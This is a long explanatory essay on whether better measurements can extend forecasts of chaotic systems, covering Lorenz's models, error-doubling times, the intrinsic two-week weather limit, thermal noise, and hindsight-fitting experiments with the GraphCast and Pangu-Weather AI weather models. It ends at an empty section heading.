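# Whether more sensing and data can extend prediction in chaotic systems

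## Chaos, error growth and the price of a longer forecast

A chaotic system follows fixed rules with no randomness, yet two nearly identical states of it drift apart exponentially. The weather is the standard example, but turbulent fluids, some asteroid orbits and a few equations short enough to fit on one line are also chaotic. A forecast starts from a measurement, every measurement is slightly wrong, and the system's own rules magnify the error until the forecast is no better than a guess. Better instruments reduce the initial error. How much this extends the forecast is mathematically clear for simple systems but still disputed for the atmosphere.

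### Lorenz's three equations

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz supplied the textbook case. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, reduced a layer of fluid, warmed from below, to three numbers that change with time:

dX/dt = 10(Y − X)

dY/dt = X(28 − Z) − Y

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

X stands for the strength of the overturning motion, Y for the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z for how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. Lorenz solved the equations step by step on a Royal McBee LGP-30 computer, which took about a second per step. The solution circled one of two states of steady convection in widening loops, then crossed to the other and later back. The number of loops between crossings never settled into a pattern.

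Lorenz then listed the peak value of Z on each loop and found that each peak determined the next. He idealised the relation as a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 if it is below one half, and otherwise doubles it and subtracts the result from 2. Either way, a small gap between two starting numbers doubles. After k loops a gap of ε becomes 2ᵏε, so ten loops magnify it about a thousand times and twenty loops about a million. Lorenz concluded that if the atmosphere behaves like this, no method can predict the sufficiently distant future unless the present is known exactly. He could not say how distant that was, only that it might be "a few days or a few centuries".

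The general measure of this growth is the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run rate at which a very small error grows along one direction. A system with three variables has three exponents, and it is chaotic if at least one of them is positive. The largest, written λ, matters most because almost any small error soon grows in proportion to e^(λt), whatever direction it started in, as Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues show in their review *Predictability*. The error-doubling time is ln 2 divided by λ. For Lorenz's equations, *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data* (Schötz and Boers, 2025) gives λ as about 0.906 per unit of model time, so the doubling time is 0.77 units. One loop takes about 0.7 units, so an error nearly doubles on every loop, much as it does under the idealised rule.

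λ is an average, though, and single forecasts can stray far from it. Palmer and Hagedorn, in *Predictability of Weather and Climate*, make the point with ensembles, sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states. How fast an ensemble spreads in Lorenz's system depends on the region it passes through, so some forecasts outlast others that began with equally good measurements.

### The logarithm in the horizon

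The forecast horizon is the lead time at which forecast error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate. Call the starting error δ and the tolerable error Δ. After a time t the error has grown to δe^(λt). Setting that equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) traces the phrase "horizon of predictability" to James Lighthill, who in 1986 apologised for misleading the educated public about how predictable Newton's laws make the world.

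The forecast time T grows only with the logarithm of precision. Each extra day, whether the second or the twentieth, requires multiplying Δ/δ by the same factor, e^λ, with λ measured per day. If errors double every day, this factor is 2. A starting measurement ten times as precise then extends the forecast by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 days, and one a thousand times as precise extends it by about 10 days. An extra month requires a starting measurement about a billion times as precise. Tolerating twice the error in the forecast also adds one day.

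Schötz and Boers in effect tested the formula. They computed a very precise solution of Lorenz's equations, rounded the starting state, and timed how long a forecast from the rounded state stayed close to the original solution. With 32-bit numbers, good to about seven digits, it lasted 15.7 Lyapunov times (one Lyapunov time is 1/λ). With 64-bit numbers, which made the starting state some 500 million times more precise, it lasted 34.7, a little more than twice as long. The 64-bit format carries 29 more binary digits of precision, so the formula predicts a gain of 29 × ln 2, or 20.1 Lyapunov times. They measured a gain of 19.0.

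Weather forecasters usually set the tolerable error by comparison with climatology, the long-run statistics of a place and season, which can itself serve as a forecast. Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, put the horizon at the lead time when an ensemble stops being more skilful than the climatological distribution. Another common measure is the anomaly correlation, which compares the predicted departures from normal with the observed ones. According to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2015), a value of 60% marks the end of useful skill for the largest weather patterns, and at 50% the forecast's error equals that of predicting the average. The same forecasts can therefore have several horizons, so a claim about the limit of prediction means little unless it states the threshold.

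Exponential error growth also has to stop, because two forecasts cannot differ by more than two randomly chosen weather maps do. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, modelled this levelling off as dE/dt = aE − bE², where E is the error and a is its growth rate while the error is small. The second term stops the growth near that limit. It hardly changes how much the starting error must shrink to gain extra days, because a tenfold cut in a small starting error still delays the whole error curve by (ln 10)/a.

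### How fast weather errors double

The range of a forecast then depends on how quickly errors double, and estimates of that doubling time have fallen. Lorenz recounted the early ones in 1982. His own 28-variable model of 1965 gave four days. In 1966, Jule Charney and colleagues settled on five days, using the first global circulation models. Joseph Smagorinsky's 1969 model, which included moisture, gave three. Lorenz then got 2.4 days from 100 days of ECMWF forecasts.

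Recent figures for error growth come from machine-learning weather models, which are trained on records of past weather. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) added slight random noise to the starting states of twenty GraphCast forecasts spread over 2020 and compared each with the same forecast without the noise. The differences shrank at first, then doubled about once a day from day three. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports doubling times of 1.5 to 2.3 days for a group of such models, based on the growth of their actual forecast errors. Those errors start out large, and large errors double more slowly, which probably explains most of the gap.

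| Estimate | Kind of model | Doubling time | Gain from ten times the precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz, 1965 | 28 variables | 4 days | 13 days |
| Charney and colleagues, 1966 | early global models | 5 days | 17 days |
| Smagorinsky, 1969 | nine levels, with moisture | 3 days | 10 days |
| Lorenz, 1982 | ECMWF operational model | 2.4 days | 8 days |
| *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* | several machine-learning models | 1.5–2.3 days | 5–8 days |
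| Vonich and Hakim | GraphCast, twin forecasts | about 1 day | 3.3 days |

The last column applies the horizon formula to each estimate. Measuring the atmosphere ten times more accurately would extend the forecast by more than two weeks according to the 1966 figures, but by half a week according to the lowest recent figure.

### From precision to instruments

Suppose N thermometers measure the same air, each with an independent random error of typical size s. When the readings are averaged, errors of opposite sign partly cancel. The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of the readings has variance Ns², and dividing it by N gives an average with variance s²/N. The typical error of the average is therefore s/√N, so halving it takes four times as many thermometers.

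Under the horizon formula, this means that if errors double every day, each extra day of forecast requires four times as many sensors, and ten extra days require about a million times as many. A single instrument that is ten times more accurate reduces error as much as a hundred old ones, and is often cheaper.

Even these terms are generous, because real instruments share mistakes. Thermometers from one factory can carry the same calibration error. Satellite readings can all pass through the same flawed conversion from radiation to temperature. Averaging does nothing to an error that every sensor has in common. If any two sensors' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average is

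s √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

and however large N becomes, this never falls below s√ρ. A correlation of just 0.01 is enough to do damage. A hundred sensors then cut the error to 0.14s instead of 0.10s, and a million sensors cannot get it under 0.10s. The whole gain in forecast length, compared with one sensor, tops out at 3.3 doubling times. Past that point money is better spent on checking the instruments against an independent standard, or on buying a different kind.

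The square-root rule applies to repeated measurements of one quantity, but weather networks mostly spread their sensors out. A first barometer in an empty stretch of ocean can be far more useful than another one in a city. Forecasters also get more from their readings through data assimilation, which combines a model's short forecast with new observations to estimate the current state. Spreading sensors out and assimilating data can both do better than the square-root rule for a while, but errors still grow exponentially once the forecast starts.

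### What sensing cannot fix

A forecast can fail because of initial-condition error, model error or outside noise. Initial-condition error is the difference between the state a forecast starts from and the true state. Model error arises because the forecast model's rules differ from those of the real system. *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (Vannitsem, 2017) counts missing processes, crude treatment of small-scale processes and numerical inaccuracy as model error. Outside noise is any disturbance from beyond what the model describes, such as a volcanic eruption for a weather model.

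More sensing directly reduces only initial-condition error, and model error limits what that can achieve. According to Vannitsem, model error grows at first as a power of time, while initial-condition error grows roughly exponentially. But once the model has introduced an error into the forecast, chaos amplifies it like any other. A simple model of this is dE/dt = λE + m, where E is the forecast error, λ is its exponential growth rate and m is the error the model adds per day. If the doubling time is one day and m is 1% of the tolerable error, a forecast that starts with an error of 1% of the tolerable size lasts 5.4 days, compared with 6.6 days under a perfect model. With the imperfect model, even a perfect starting measurement would extend the forecast to at most 6.1 days, a gain of less than one day.

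The experiments of Schötz and Boers show the same thing. Their method learned Lorenz's rules from data by fitting polynomials. With data accurate to more than 150 digits, the horizon formula gives a limit of about 345 Lyapunov times. The forecasts lasted about 105, probably because the polynomials stopped at degree 16 and could not approximate the rules closely enough. When the researchers spaced the data so that a polynomial of degree 8 could reproduce the rules exactly, the forecasts lasted more than 322.

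For real weather, the two errors are harder to separate. In 1982, Lorenz took pairs of ECMWF forecasts for the same day, launched on different days, and measured how fast they diverged. Since the same model had produced both, the divergence came from chaos alone. He then measured how fast the forecasts diverged from ECMWF's analysis of the actual weather, a rate that also reflects the model's faults. This second rate was roughly twice the first, so about half the daily growth in error came from the model. Lorenz estimated that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time without any improvement in the one-day forecast. Comparing pairs of forecasts from the same model is still the usual approach, and *Forecast error growth* (2024) uses pairs launched at the same moment. But Lorenz recognised that two model forecasts diverge as fast as two real atmospheres would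 only if the model is realistic, and by then more realistic models had shown faster divergence.

Observations help reduce model error indirectly, by showing forecasters where the model's rules are wrong and by providing training data for learning methods. They help less with outside noise. Data on today's air can't reveal next month's volcanic eruption; instruments can only record its effects once they arrive, so that the next forecast starts with them included. Seismometers on the volcano might give some warning, but using them enlarges the system under observation, adding new variables to measure and new rules to get right.

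### Whether every horizon has a price

If the model is perfect and nothing disturbs the system from outside, T in the formula grows without limit as δ shrinks. δ must shrink exponentially as T grows, but every finite T can be reached with some nonzero δ. Schötz and Boers accordingly hold that chaotic systems are in principle predictable over arbitrarily long times, given enough sufficiently precise measurements. Their claim is hard to fault for a system of three equations.

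Lorenz doubted that halving the observational errors would extend weather forecasts by three days, although a three-day doubling time implies that it should. He called halving them a "rather costly but not impossible task". But errors in thunderstorms and smaller features double in hours or minutes, and he had calculated that within a day or so they would spoil the large-scale forecast about as badly as the gaps in the observing network already did. *Predictability in the large* argues more generally that in systems with many characteristic times, the prediction horizon may have no relation to the largest Lyapunov exponent. In turbulence, *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) finds that the error of a prediction depends on the starting error at short lead times but not at the longest ones.

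If that holds for the weather, more precise measurements will at some point stop extending the forecast. The only obstacle to a longer forecast may be the exponential increase in precision it requires, which enough money and ingenuity could keep achieving, or there may be horizons that no measurement can extend, however precise.

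## Why the weather may have a horizon that no precision can move

In 1969 Lorenz proposed that some fluids have a forecast horizon that better measurements cannot extend. Such a fluid follows fixed rules, yet in his words it is "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". His three equations of 1963 have no such horizon, because they describe a single overturning motion with nothing smaller inside it. The atmosphere contains cyclones a thousand kilometres wide, clouds within the cyclones, and eddies within the clouds, down to a few millimetres across. Lorenz's argument depends on small motions changing faster than large ones.

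### How errors climb from eddies to storms

An eddy, or swirl of air, keeps its shape for roughly the time air takes to cross it, called its turnover time. Suppose a network measures every eddy wider than 1 km perfectly and misses all the smaller ones. A forecast then has no information about the small eddies, so its error at that scale is already as large as it can get. The small eddies push around the air inside eddies about twice as wide, and after about one turnover time of these larger eddies, the forecast can no longer predict them either. The error spreads to larger and larger eddies in the same way, and eventually to cyclones. With a finer network, the error would start in smaller eddies, but this would delay its spread only briefly because smaller eddies have shorter turnover times.

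Lorenz estimated the times involved without simulating any particular flow. He sorted the motion into bands by size and worked out how the average error in each band would grow:

d²Zₖ/dt² = Σₗ Cₖₗ Zₗ

Zₖ is the energy of the error in band k, and Cₖₗ measures how strongly an error in band l drives the error in band k. The error in a band stopped growing once it saturated. With sizes and energies like those of the atmosphere, cumulus clouds were predictable for about an hour, cyclones for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks. Shrinking an already small initial error did not lengthen these times.

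Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives a simplified version. In it, a weather model with perfect observations divides the air into boxes, ignores everything smaller than a box, and forecasts cyclones seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes lets the model include smaller eddies. If errors in these eddies double twice as fast, the finer model gains only three and a half days. Each further halving gains half as much as the one before, so the total approaches 14 days but never passes it, even with infinitely small boxes.

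### Adding up the turnover times

The real ratio between one step and the next depends on the energy spectrum, which shows how much of the wind's kinetic energy belongs to motions of each size. Physicists plot it against the wavenumber k, which is 2π divided by the size L. In three-dimensional turbulence the energy falls off as k^(−5/3). Eddies of size L then have a typical speed u of about (εL)^(1/3), where ε is the dissipation rate, the energy that each kilogram of air loses to friction per second. The turnover time is therefore

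τ = L/u = L^(2/3) / ε^(1/3)

With a dissipation rate of 10⁻⁴ m²/s³, an eddy 1 km wide turns over in about 2,150 seconds, or 36 minutes. Halving the width multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. If an error needs one turnover time to spread to each new size, an error that starts out infinitely small in scale saturates the 1 km eddies after

36 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = 36 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 97 minutes

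So perfect knowledge of every eddy 1 km wide or smaller would extend the forecast by about 97 minutes. Measuring eddies down to 100 m would provide 76 of those minutes, and measuring all the smaller ones would add the other 21.

| Eddy width | Turnover time | Time for the smallest errors to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 1 km | 36 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| 10 km | 2.8 hours | 7.5 hours |
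| 100 km | 13 hours | 1.5 days |
| 400 km | 1.4 days | 3.7 days |

The figures are rough because the delay per doubling of width need not be exactly one turnover time. A different delay would change the totals, but they would still be finite.

A steep enough spectrum removes the limit. If the energy falls off as k^(−p), the turnover time varies as L^((3−p)/2). At p = 3 the exponent is zero, so eddies of every size take equally long to turn over. Each halving of the smallest measured size then adds the same amount of time to the forecast, so the horizon grows logarithmically without bound, as it does in ordinary chaos.

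The atmosphere has both kinds of spectrum. In *Atmospheric Predictability*, Durran and Gingrich (2014) report that aircraft measurements show a k^(−5/3) spectrum for widths below about 400 km and a gradual shift to k^(−3) above that. Cyclones lie mostly in the steeper range, where better measurements should keep extending forecasts. But errors from small eddies and clouds spread into that range within a few days, however well a network has measured the cyclones.

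### The real butterfly effect and ordinary chaos

Palmer, Döring and Seregin argue in *The real butterfly effect* (2014) that this barrier is what Lorenz meant by his butterfly, and that popular accounts have confused it with the chaos in his 1963 system. Forecasts of the 1963 system can reach any lead time if the starting error is small enough, but forecasts of the 1969 system cannot go beyond a certain lead time unless the starting error is exactly zero. Mathematicians call this a singular limit, meaning that the outcome at zero error differs from the outcome as the error approaches zero. The largest Lyapunov exponent, which is fixed in ordinary chaos, grows towards infinity as ever smaller and faster eddies are included.

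Real air has a smallest eddy, because viscosity, the internal friction of the air, smooths out anything much narrower than the Kolmogorov length. At the dissipation rate used above, this length is about 2.4 mm, and eddies of that width turn over in about 0.4 seconds. There are no smaller, faster eddies in which errors could grow more quickly, so the logarithmic formula applies again and enough precision could, in principle, extend a forecast to any horizon. But if the error at that size grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) per turnover, a measurement a million times as precise extends the forecast by only about five seconds. One extra day would require an improvement by a factor with some 97,000 digits.

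*The real butterfly effect* claims only that the barrier holds in the atmosphere for errors that are small compared with weather systems but still large compared with the motions that viscosity damps. It also describes the effect as intermittent, strong on some days and weak on others. When Palmer wrote in 2024, it was still unknown whether the effect is a strict mathematical property of the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow. The question is related to the Clay Institute's prize problem on whether those equations always have smooth, unique solutions.

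### Tests with weather models

Meteorologists distinguish two limits on how far ahead weather can be predicted. The practical limit is how far forecasts reach with present instruments, methods and models. The intrinsic limit is how far they would reach with a near-perfect model and an arbitrarily small but nonzero starting error. Nobody can measure the intrinsic limit directly, because the real atmosphere can't be rerun from a slightly different start. Researchers therefore again run nearly identical forecasts with one model and time how long they take to become as different as random weather maps.

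In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested how much smaller initial errors would extend forecasts, using ECMWF's operational model with a grid spacing of 9 km. They ran ten-member ensembles for 20 days from six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one set, the members' starting states differed by as much as ECMWF's uncertainty about the current state, and in the other by a tenth of that. The spread of the ensembles saturated after 10 to 12 days with present-day errors and after 14 to 15 with the reduced errors. By the usual threshold of 60% anomaly correlation, forecasts stayed useful for 13 to 15 days instead of about 10.

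One of the forecasts illustrates saturation. In early January 2016, a cold surge hit northern Europe, while temperatures in the United States were near normal or mild. A 15-day forecast from one of the slightly altered starting states predicted that northern Europe would be a little warmer than normal and most of the contiguous United States would be extremely cold.

The gain from a tenfold cut is smaller than ordinary chaos would give. Zhang and colleagues estimated that halving the present error would add two days. At that rate a tenfold cut should add 6.6 days, but their runs gained three to five. They fitted the growth with

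dE/dt = (aE + b)(1 − E)

where E is the error energy as a fraction of its saturated value, a is the growth rate of errors in cyclones, and b is the error that clouds and other small motions feed in from below. The equation closely resembles the one for model error in the previous section, with thunderstorms in place of a faulty model. Starting from E = 0, the error reaches half its saturated value after ln(2 + a/b)/(a + b), which is a finite time. When Zhang and colleagues put a starting value of 10⁻¹⁰ into the fitted equation, the forecast gained only hours or perhaps minutes over the runs with a tenth of today's error. This last result extrapolates a formula and does not come from a forecast run, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

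The horizon also grew with the size of the motions, roughly as the turnover times suggest. Errors saturated in less than three days for motions narrower than 200 km and in less than five days for those narrower than 400 km. The series above gives 2.3 and 3.7 days.

A 9 km grid is too coarse to simulate most thunderstorms. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran one pair of ten-day forecasts with an American model at 3 km, and the errors grew at a rate within the range of the ECMWF runs. Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, used a 4 km grid of nearly 37 million cells. He added random noise of about 0.01 °C to the temperatures, far below any observing error, and compared the altered runs with an unaltered one over periods of 10, 15 and 20 days. For the first two days the errors grew mainly in rising moist air, much as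 they do in turbulence with a k^(−5/3) spectrum. From then until about day 13 they grew with the instability that feeds mid-latitude cyclones, as they would under a k^(−3) spectrum. Judt put the limit of prediction at two to three weeks.

*The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather* (Selz, Riemer and Craig, 2022) examines where the practical limit gives way to the intrinsic one. It uses 31-day forecasts from 12 dates spread over a year, with starting errors set to 100%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 0.1% of today's. *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction* (Craig and Selz) summarises the results, counting a forecast as lost when the energy of the difference between runs reaches half its saturation level. By that measure, the horizon is 8.5 days with present errors and 13 days at the intrinsic limit. Cutting the errors to about 10% of today's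 achieves nearly all of that gain. ECMWF's real forecasts last about seven days by the same measure, so perfecting the model alone would add one or two days.

Heat released by condensing water in clouds drives the rapid growth of very small errors. But Selz and colleagues found that this process hardly matters, on average, at today's error levels, where errors in the large-scale winds dominate. Their 40 km grid could not simulate individual storms, so they used a scheme with a random element to represent them. With a non-random scheme, the horizon was 5–10% longer, or about a day, when starting errors were small.

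Three groups using different models thus estimate an intrinsic limit of about two weeks or somewhat more. They tested few starting dates, and their models may share faults. Zhang and colleagues expect more detailed models to show faster error growth at small scales, which would mean their estimate is too long, though they acknowledge it could instead be too short. Vonich and Hakim's forecasts beyond 30 days with an AI model challenge the limit more directly. The limit applies to the weather at a given moment, but averages over large areas and several weeks can remain predictable for longer.

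### Objections to the 1969 model

Durran and Gingrich accept Lorenz's mathematics but dispute the importance of butterflies. They point to a second experiment in his paper that later researchers mostly overlooked. Lorenz had first put a tiny error into one of the smallest eddies. In the second experiment, he put the same amount of error energy into the largest ones, and predictability disappeared just as fast. Errors in large motions spread very quickly to small ones, saturate them, and then spread back to larger scales as if they had started in the small motions.

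Large motions carry much more energy than small ones, so the same absolute error is a much smaller fraction of their energy. With a k^(−5/3) spectrum, a 100% error in the energy at a wavelength of 10 km degrades a forecast as much as a 0.2% error at 400 km. Even if butterflies all over the world flapped in coordination and made the 10 cm motions completely wrong, an error of a billionth of a percent at 400 km would have the same effect.

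Durran and Gingrich checked an improved version of Lorenz's model against 100-member ensembles for two winter storms on the American East Coast. The improved model reproduced error growth over 36 hours surprisingly well for something so simple. They then removed the starting errors from all scales below 400 km, which had almost no effect on the forecast error from six hours onward. When they instead kept the small-scale errors and removed the large-scale ones, errors at about 100 km took three times as long to reach the same size.

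These results mainly concern the practical limit, and they agree with those of Selz and colleagues. Today's forecasts fail because of slight errors in broad wind patterns, so measuring small eddies perfectly without correcting those errors would hardly improve forecasts. Correcting them would still leave the intrinsic limit, because errors would continue to spread from small scales to larger ones.

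Other critics question the model itself. Their main complaint, which Rotunno and Snyder set out in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow but gave them a k^(−5/3) spectrum, when such flow produces k^(−3). Rotunno and Snyder replaced his equations with a set that does produce k^(−5/3), and the finite limit on predictability remained. With a k^(−3) spectrum it disappeared, so the spectrum mattered much more than the choice of equations. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) reports that in two-dimensional flow without viscosity, interactions among many motions can even make the large ones more predictable. This is a serious objection to the popular idea that a butterfly can steer the weather, but a weaker one to Lorenz's theory, which sets no limit for a k^(−3) spectrum.

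The 1969 model also leaves out clouds and the instability that produces mid-latitude cyclones, and it treats every place and direction as the same. The familiar two-week figure goes back to a different model, a 1960s circulation model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz's theory therefore explains why a limit could exist, but the evidence that it is near two weeks has to come from full weather models.

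In Physics Today's *butterfly effects*, a reply to Palmer, Pielke, Shen and Zeng object that a butterfly's disturbance is so small that molecular friction wipes it out before it can grow, so it cannot cause a tornado. They may well be right about the butterfly, but a thunderstorm that the observing network has misplaced by a few kilometres is far too large for friction to erase. The molecules that cause the friction also disturb the air.

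### Thermal noise as a floor

Viscosity comes from the random motion of molecules, which also jostles the air, an effect called thermal noise. The usual Navier–Stokes equations include viscosity but omit thermal noise, which is why *Onsager's "Ideal Turbulence" Theory* (2024) describes them as physically inconsistent. Most researchers long assumed that the omission mattered only at molecular distances, but *Dissipation-Range Fluid Turbulence and Thermal Noise* (2021) puts the scale at which thermal noise takes over just below the Kolmogorov length, which is about a millimetre in air.

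McMullen and colleagues tested this in 2022 by simulating a decaying turbulent gas as molecules instead of a smooth fluid. According to *Large-scale influence of numerical noises as artificial stochastic disturbances* (2022), the Navier–Stokes equations predicted that the energy would fall exponentially at the smallest scales, but in the molecular simulation it rose with the square of the wavenumber. The two results diverged at lengths far greater than the distance a molecule travels between collisions. The simulation showed that thermal noise alters the smallest eddies, but did not show whether it affects the large ones.

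In *Effect of thermal fluctuations on spectra and predictability in compressible decaying turbulence*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) looked for that effect by running simulations that started with the same large-scale flow but different random molecular motion. By the end, the large-scale patterns had visibly diverged. However, the flows were only mildly turbulent, and each simulated particle stood for thousands of real molecules, which exaggerates the noise.

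The Reynolds number, a standard measure of turbulence, is about 230 million in the lowest kilometre of the air, while the best full simulations with thermal noise reach about 500. So in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) used a simplified model called a shell model, which keeps a single complex number for the motion at each size, with each size half the one before. They added thermal noise of realistic strength, about 10⁻³⁹ in the model's units, and ran the model many times from the same starting state.

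The runs differed first at the smallest sizes, and the differences then spread to larger ones, as Lorenz had described. For eddies wider than about 10 cm, the variance between runs reached half its maximum after 3.4 turnover times, regardless of the strength of the noise. (The simple series above is somewhat too fast, since it gives 2.7 turnover times for complete disagreement.) At the dissipation rate they chose for air near the ground, 3.4 turnover times is about two seconds for eddies 10 cm wide and 17 minutes for eddies 1 km wide. Changing the type of noise did not change the final spread of outcomes. They roughly estimate that the flow would become predictable again only if the noise were weaker than e^(−√Re), where Re is the Reynolds number. For the lowest kilometre of the air, that threshold is about 10⁻⁶⁶⁰⁰.

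If real air behaves like the shell model, even a perfect measurement of every eddy would go out of date within minutes at the scale of a small cloud, because molecular motion keeps adding new disturbances. Avoiding this would require tracking every molecule, and each cubic metre of air contains some 10²⁵ of them. But Bandak and colleagues acknowledge that their result still needs confirmation beyond the shell model, which has no clouds, no layers of warm and cold air, and no eddies wider than a kilometre. The model cannot show how long molecular noise takes to change the path of a cyclone. Weather models still give the best estimate of that time, about two weeks.

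## What AI weather models show about the two-week limit

The two-week estimate comes from physics-based models, which solve the equations of air flow on a grid. Vonich and Hakim used an AI model, which learned from weather records instead, to make useful forecasts almost four weeks ahead. Either the atmosphere can be predicted more than two weeks ahead, or the experiment measured something other than predictability.

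### Fitting the start to the weather that followed

GraphCast, the model in the experiment, is a neural network that takes two maps of the global atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the map six hours after the second. Feeding each output back in extends the forecast. GraphCast's training data came from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis (a record of past weather made by running one data assimilation system over old observations). Vonich and Hakim used a version with a 1-degree grid (about 110 km at the equator), trained on data from 1979 to 2015.

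They ran forecasts from the ERA5 state at 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and measured the error against ERA5 every six hours. Every operation in a neural network has a derivative, so they could calculate how a small change in each starting value would alter a forecast's total error. They adjusted all the starting values in the direction that reduced the error, ran the forecast again, and repeated this up to 100 times. They began with a two-day forecast and lengthened it by three days at a time, because fitting a long forecast all at once tends to stop improving while the error is still large.

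At ten days, the squared error was on average 86% lower than in forecasts from the unadjusted ERA5 states, so the typical error was about 63% lower. The squared error fell by at least 77% for every date. For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim extended the fitting to 32 days. The resulting forecasts were about as accurate on day 15 as ordinary ones on day 5. Their anomaly correlation for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard map of the large-scale flow about 5.5 km up, stayed above 60% for 27.5 days. The forecasts still showed some skill at 33 days. Twelve further cases based on a different reanalysis, MERRA-2, gave similar gains.

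The adjustments were small, typically 0.3 °C in the temperature about 1.5 km up, 0.4 m/s in the wind near the jet stream and 5 m in the 500 hPa height. Any analysis normally has errors of that size, so the better starting states lay within the present uncertainty about the weather.

### What hindsight can prove

Vonich and Hakim describe the result as an existence proof. For each date, there is a starting state from which GraphCast roughly reproduces the weather of the following weeks. But to find that state, they needed data from those weeks, which a forecaster wouldn't have yet.

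They also define the limit of prediction as the lead time beyond which adjusting the starting conditions no longer reduces the error. The intrinsic limit, by contrast, is how long two nearly identical atmospheres stay alike. A model could follow the path the weather took even if a slightly different atmosphere would have diverged from it within two weeks.

Lorenz's idealised doubling rule provides an extreme example. For any sequence of 30 coin tosses, there is a starting number between 0 and 1 from which the rule produces a value in the lower half of the range for each head and in the upper half for each tail. Anyone can work out this number to about one part in a billion once the tosses are over, but it does not help predict the 31st toss.

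Adjusting GraphCast's starting state can't make its forecast match a weather sequence to any desired accuracy, since ten times as many rounds of fitting brought no appreciable further gain. The adjusted state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32-day sequence it has to reproduce, although neighbouring values on a weather map are so closely related that this comparison overstates how hard the sequence is to match. The average adjustment also makes physical sense. It strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and balloon measurements suggest that part of this circulation is too weak in ERA5.

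However, adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%. Nearly all the gain came from changes specific to one date, and these lost most of their resemblance to later adjustments within a day or two, so a forecaster could not simply reuse last week's corrections.

Measuring such a state directly would be even harder. At GraphCast's doubling time of about a day, small differences grow about 17 million times between day three and day 27. Keeping the error in the 500 hPa height within 80 m on day 27 therefore requires a starting height accurate to roughly 0.005 mm, at least in the patterns that grow. Vonich and Hakim had a similar problem in their computations. Beyond 14 days, the necessary adjustments became too fine for 32-bit numbers, and they had to switch to 64-bit ones. So even if GraphCast is right and there is no barrier at two weeks, each extra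 day of prediction still requires a starting state about twice as accurate.

### Better starting states or a corrected model

Adjusting the starting state can also compensate for a fault in the model. Suppose GraphCast moves storms eastward slightly too fast. Fitting could then shift them west at the start, which would improve the forecast but make the starting state less accurate. The adjustments might also improve the forecast through quirks of the network, much as tiny changes to a photograph can make an image classifier mislabel it.

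As a check, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design, because a true correction should help both models. Pangu-Weather's gain peaked on day four, when its squared error was 21% lower, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. The comparison is slightly unfair because Pangu-Weather takes in one map instead of two and leaves out vertical wind, so it received only part of each adjustment. Their earlier study of one event, the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, had found similar gains in both models, but the larger sample did not.

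Vonich and Hakim (2026) returned to the problem in November with *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They first kept the starting state fixed and fitted small corrections to GraphCast's internal weights for each of 36 dates in 2017. This cut the ten-day error by 86%, about as much as adjusting the starting state did. Corrections with only 1,536 adjustable numbers, 0.004% of the model's parameter count, still cut it by 71%. Hindsight evidently improves a forecast whether it is used to adjust the starting state or the model, so a large gain from adjusting the starting state is weak evidence that the error came from there.

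They then adjusted both the starting state and GraphCast's weights, using Pangu-Weather as a check. In each round, the method kept a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' ten-day forecasts. If only GraphCast's forecast improved, the method corrected GraphCast's weights instead. The table gives the average reduction in 500 hPa height error over days one to ten.

| What the fitting changed | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
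|---|---|---|
| Starting state, without the gate | 79% | 14% |
| Starting state, with the gate | 31% | 21% |
| Gated starting state plus GraphCast's weights | 75% | – |

More than half of GraphCast's gain disappeared when the starting state also had to suit a second model. The remaining 21–31% reduction in error extends the forecast by only half a day to a little over a day, if errors double every 1.5 to 2.3 days, as *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* found for a group of AI models.

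That figure could be too high or too low. The gate selected changes that improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts of weather already on record, so Pangu-Weather was no longer an independent check. Both models also learned from ERA5 and may share its faults. On the other hand, Pangu-Weather's own errors limit how much it can gain from more accurate starting conditions.

Vonich and Hakim now write that they are less certain the 30-day forecasts point to a longer intrinsic limit. When they gave GraphCast a separate correction for each forecast day, the squared error fell by 87%, compared with 76–80% for the other methods. The extra freedom improved the fit, but they could not tell how much of the improvement was real correction and how much was overfitting to one particular sequence.

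### The missing fast growth

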